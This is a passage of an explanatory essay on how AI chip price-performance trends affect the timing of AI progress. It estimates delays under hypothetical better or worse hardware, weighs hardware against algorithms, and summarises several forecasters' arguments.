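| Fastest GPUs at each date (Epoch AI) | 2.95 | 10 |
| GPUs typically used in machine learning (Epoch AI) | 2.07 | 7 |
| AI chips since the early 2010s (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 8 |
| The average dollar spent on AI chips, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 | 6 |

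The choice of trend matters a lot over long periods. Someone who assumed in 2010 that computing would keep getting ten times cheaper every four years would have expected a dollar to buy 10,000 times as much computing by 2026. At one doubling every 2.5 years, the increase was about 84-fold.

Even the latest figure, 49% a year (Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66%), is an average over very uneven progress. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are also based on the chips' rated speeds, so a buyer with poor software gets less performance for the money.

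Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that leading systems' computation per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 each year.

 

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says the energy efficiency of individual chips improves by about 40% a year. In its own example, Nvidia's B200 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, which works out at 32% a year. Developers have increased the computation used in training faster than efficiency has improved, so the power needed to train a frontier model still doubles roughly every year.

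### If chips had been ten times worse

Suppose every chip had cost ten times as much for the same speed. Developers would have reached each level of training computation later, once growth had made up the missing factor of ten. If the computation they can afford grows by a factor *g* each year, then

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

If spending and running time are fixed, training computation grows only as fast as price-performance. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the annual growth factor *g* is about 1.32, and a tenfold shortfall in computation causes a delay of 8.3 years. If total training computation grows four- to fivefold a year, the same shortfall causes a delay of only 1.4 to 1.7 years.

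For 2012, the longer estimate of the delay is closer to the truth. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on two gaming cards, and nobody had much reason to give them ten times the money. Epoch AI finds that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending, but much of that money arrived because AlexNet had worked. If AlexNet had come later, we couldn't count on that spending to shorten the delay.

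A delay of several years seems likely, but eight is still probably too long. The team could have trained one network for two months instead of six days, although it would have had to try far fewer designs. Google was already using 16,000 CPU cores for a single experiment and could have paid for more.

Spending is growing quickly in 2026, with the cost of training leading models rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A delay of about 1.5 years is therefore a better estimate than one that assumes fixed spending, but only if worse chips would have left that growth unchanged. They probably would have slowed it, because models would have cost more to run and attracted fewer paying customers.

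The short delay also depends on the boom continuing. Suppose training computation grows 4.5-fold a year until the start of 2030, when spending levels off and only price-performance keeps improving, doubling every 2.5 years.

| Level of computation reached with actual chips | Same level reached with chips ten times worse | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | Mid-2029 | 1.5 |
| Start of 2029 | Late 2032 | 3.9 |
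| Start of 2030 | Spring 2038 | 8.3 |

Bad chips would therefore delay advanced AI the most if it needs about as much computation as the boom can deliver before it ends. If it needs much less, developers could make up for bad chips by spending more.

The choice between today's leading chips changes performance per dollar by much less than a factor of ten. According to Epoch AI, at the end of 2025 a dollar bought about 2.5 times as much rated performance from Google's TPU v6e as from Nvidia's GB300. Epoch priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, so part of that gap is Nvidia's profit margin. Even the full gap equals about seven months of growth in computation, at a rate of 4.5-fold a year.

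### Did computation cause the recent gains?

These estimates of delay assume that more computation produces better AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that improvement since 2020 has come from computation, and that no new paradigm has changed the trend. Its own figures give computation a smaller role. If computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved 3.0-fold, computation supplied 54% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Price-performance alone, which improved 32% to 49% a year, supplied between an eighth and a sixth of the combined growth.

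Price trends also suggest that better chips explain only part of AI progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Chips improved by less than 50% in a typical year, so most of the fall must have come from better algorithms and competition between developers.

But researchers need computation to find better algorithms. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of the computation that OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use for research and development. Much of the rest goes to experiments and dead ends. With chips ten times worse, researchers would have tried fewer ideas, and algorithms would also have improved more slowly, though nobody knows by how much. The simple calculation may therefore understate the delay.

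Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make it even harder to separate the two causes. Since the first one appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning (Epoch AI). Training computation had already been growing rapidly for years, so much of the faster progress is due to the new method. But the method uses more computation for each answer, which would have cost much more on worse chips.

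It also depends on memory bandwidth, which the equation leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Chip design can evidently matter in ways that operations per dollar doesn't measure.

### If a chip were ten times better

The same equation can estimate the effect of future hardware. Suppose a chip design demonstrated in December 2026 does ten times as much computation per dollar as today's chips. By a naive calculation, every later milestone would arrive about 1.5 years sooner, but most of that gain is lost between the demonstration and a working data centre.

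A leading AI chip takes a year or longer to design, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, while Hooker estimated two to three years. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, though construction can overlap with design. If the chips are in use after three years, ordinary chips will have become 2.3 to 3.3 times better per dollar, so the new design's tenfold advantage will have shrunk to between 3.0 and 4.4 times.

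Software problems could also reduce the new chip's advantage. If the chip fell as far short of its rated speed as AMD's MI300X did in the 2024 comparison with the H100, its advantage would shrink to between 1.9 and 2.8 times. At 4.5-fold growth a year, that advantage equals five to eight months of growth. If spending had levelled off by then, it would equal 2.4 to 3.7 years.

The benefit of chips that are ten times better per dollar also depends on whether they are cheaper or faster. By Jensen Huang's figures, land, power and buildings account for about $16 billion of the $55 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. If the new chips are as fast as the old ones but a tenth of the price, the whole data centre costs about $20 billion, and its owner gets only 2.8 times as much computation per dollar. If they are ten times as fast at the same price and power, the owner gets the full tenfold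 gain.

The designer would also need a factory and a supply of stacked memory, which Epoch AI describes as perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. A company with established suppliers can expand quickly. Broadcom, for example, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second (Epoch AI). A start-up with an unusual new chip would have to wait behind such customers, unless its design needed neither stacked memory nor TSMC's most advanced process.

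A new chip announced today is unlikely to change any milestone before about 2030. It could matter a lot afterwards if AI still needs far more computation and funding has become scarce.

### How far to trust the trend

If technical practicality decides which chips AI uses, price-performance should improve fairly smoothly, then slow as chips approach physical limits. Number formats already follow this pattern. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 made chips roughly eight times faster, but there is little more to gain below 4. Part of that gain came from researchers learning to train models with less precise numbers. If such methods drive the trend, further progress depends on new ones, which arrive irregularly and each give a one-time gain.

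On the markets view, a forecaster should watch demand. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A fall in demand would reduce spending first and slow improvements in chips a few years later, because today's sales pay for the next designs.

The recent record best fits the view that chip companies decide how fast price-performance improves. Price-performance stayed flat while buyers waited for Blackwell and jumped when it arrived. Nvidia could also raise price-performance immediately by accepting a lower margin, though that alone would not increase the number of chips. A forecast that extends the price-performance curve to 2030 is therefore partly a forecast of what a few companies will build and how much they will charge.

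If accident and lock-in decide which chips AI runs on, the hardware trend reflects only the designs that companies have chosen to develop, and a neglected design could produce a sudden jump above it. AI has seen one such jump, AlexNet's 35-fold speed-up on a GPU, which equals almost 13 years of progress at one doubling every 2.5 years. Forecasters who tracked only CPUs had no warning of it, but anyone who tracked GPUs had some, because GPUs had been improving gradually.

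### Four arguments from forecasters

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physical limits of computing, thinks conventional chips are close to the end of their easy gains. He estimates that a transistor of the H100's generation uses about 5 × 10<sup>−18</sup> joules per switch and that the practical minimum at high speed is about 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, so switching energy could fall only by a factor of about 2.5. Engineers could still fit 10 to 100 times as many transistors on a chip, but they would have to leave many of them idle or use elaborate cooling. Moving one bit one centimetre takes about a picojoule, a thousand times the energy he thinks a very low-precision operation could use.

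In late 2021, Cannell gave a 65% chance that AI chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028. The B200 reached that in 2024 if we count lower precision. It does three times as many operations per joule as the A100 at the same precision, and using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers gives another fourfold gain. Lower precision contributed more than anything else, which supports his argument.

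Cannell's limits apply to efficiency, but developers can also buy more power. The record for power in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Cannell thinks neuromorphic chips might get around some of the limits, but he expects human-level AI to come first on GPUs and TPUs.

Carl Shulman argues that forecasters should focus mostly on hardware because it has changed the most. Computation has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. Critics reply that a constant number of researchers can keep improving algorithms, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean labour contributes little.

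The dispute over whether hardware or algorithms matter more is hard to settle because the answer depends on the measure, as Paul Christiano's comparison of chess programs shows. A team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with modern algorithms, or on less than a thousandth with modern hardware and the old algorithms, so hardware looks more important by that measure. But algorithms look more important if the goal is to match the programs of 2015, because no affordable amount of computation would make the 1995 program that good.

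Steven Byrnes expects human-level AI to come from a different, more brain-like kind of algorithm, but he doubts that it will have to wait for new chips. He argues that GPUs wouldn't be ideal for it but would work well enough after some software research, just as chips made for graphics turned out to work for neural networks. If he is right, developers could run the new algorithm on the existing stock of GPUs right away, and progress could be abrupt.

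Barham and Isard had trouble running capsule networks on GPUs, which is a reason for some doubt. But a method that had already shown human-like abilities in small tests would attract far more programmers than capsules did, and AI systems can now write much of the code. Hardware would more likely delay the method earlier, while it still looked unpromising because it ran slowly.

The fourth argument concerns training that can't run in parallel. Today's developers split each training step among many thousands of GPUs. In the essay *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen considers what would happen if a better method needed billions of small steps, each dependent on the last. Extra GPUs would then be useless, and whoever owned the chip that finished a single step fastest would win. If that chip took 1 millisecond per step and a GPU took 50, a six-month training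 run on the chip would take 25 years on GPUs.

Branwen puts the chance of this at less than 25% and recommends insuring against it. A company spending more than $100 billion on GPUs could pay $100 million or more for the right to buy future chips from Cerebras, whose wafer-sized processor suits this kind of work. That is 0.1% of the budget, which seems cheap if the probability is anywhere near 25%. The factor of 50 may be too high, though, because Golden and colleagues found Cerebras only about four times as fast as an H100 at generating text from a small model. With a fourfold lead, the competitor would need two years instead of 25, a serious but not hopeless delay.

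### AI that helps to design chips

AI could also change the trend by making chip design faster. In 2022 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that redrawing a library of small standard circuits for each new manufacturing process had taken about ten people most of a year. An AI-based program could produce 92% of the library in a few days on a couple of GPUs.

Google has used AlphaChip to arrange the large blocks on several generations of TPU. Google reported that the system shortened the wiring on its 2024 chip by 6.2% compared with human experts' layouts. Other researchers disputed Google's earlier comparisons and found that commercial tools could do as well. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and engineers included the change in a forthcoming TPU. These are useful improvements to parts of a chip, but they are far smaller than a tenfold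 gain.

Investors expect more from AI chip design. In January 2026 Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up founded by two of AlphaChip's creators, raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion to automate chip design. The investment is not good evidence of what the technology can do.

Even if AI greatly sped up hardware progress, the effect on training would take time. Suppose AI made price-performance double every 15 months instead of every 30, starting now. After three years, developers would have 2.3 times as much computation as otherwise, equal to six to seven months of growth at 4.5-fold a year. Factories, memory plants and power stations would still take as long to build. AI might help unusual chips more by writing their software, since a lack of software is one of the main reasons they fail.

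### What would settle the dispute

The most direct way to test whether hardware or algorithms contributed more to AI progress would be to train methods from different years on the same chips, each with a wide range of computing budgets. Hardware would explain most of the progress if older methods kept improving with more computation and came close to newer ones, while algorithms would explain most of it if older methods stopped improving early. It would be harder to test how much algorithms themselves depend on hardware, but a laboratory could give similar research teams very different amounts of computation for a year and compare the methods they discovered.

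The gap between China and the United States provides a rough natural experiment. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Epoch AI). If algorithms were equally good and computing power grew 4.5-fold a year, a sevenfold disadvantage should put Chinese developers about 16 months behind. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that their lag had averaged seven months since 2023. This suggests that a shortage of computing power delays progress less than the simple calculation predicts. However, Chinese developers also learn from American models and rent chips abroad, so their lag is shorter than it would be if they relied only on their own algorithms and chips.

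A better test may come soon. If training runs stop getting longer around 2027 and nothing replaces that source of growth, training computation will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. If models still improve at the same rate, forecasters would have good reason to give chips less weight.
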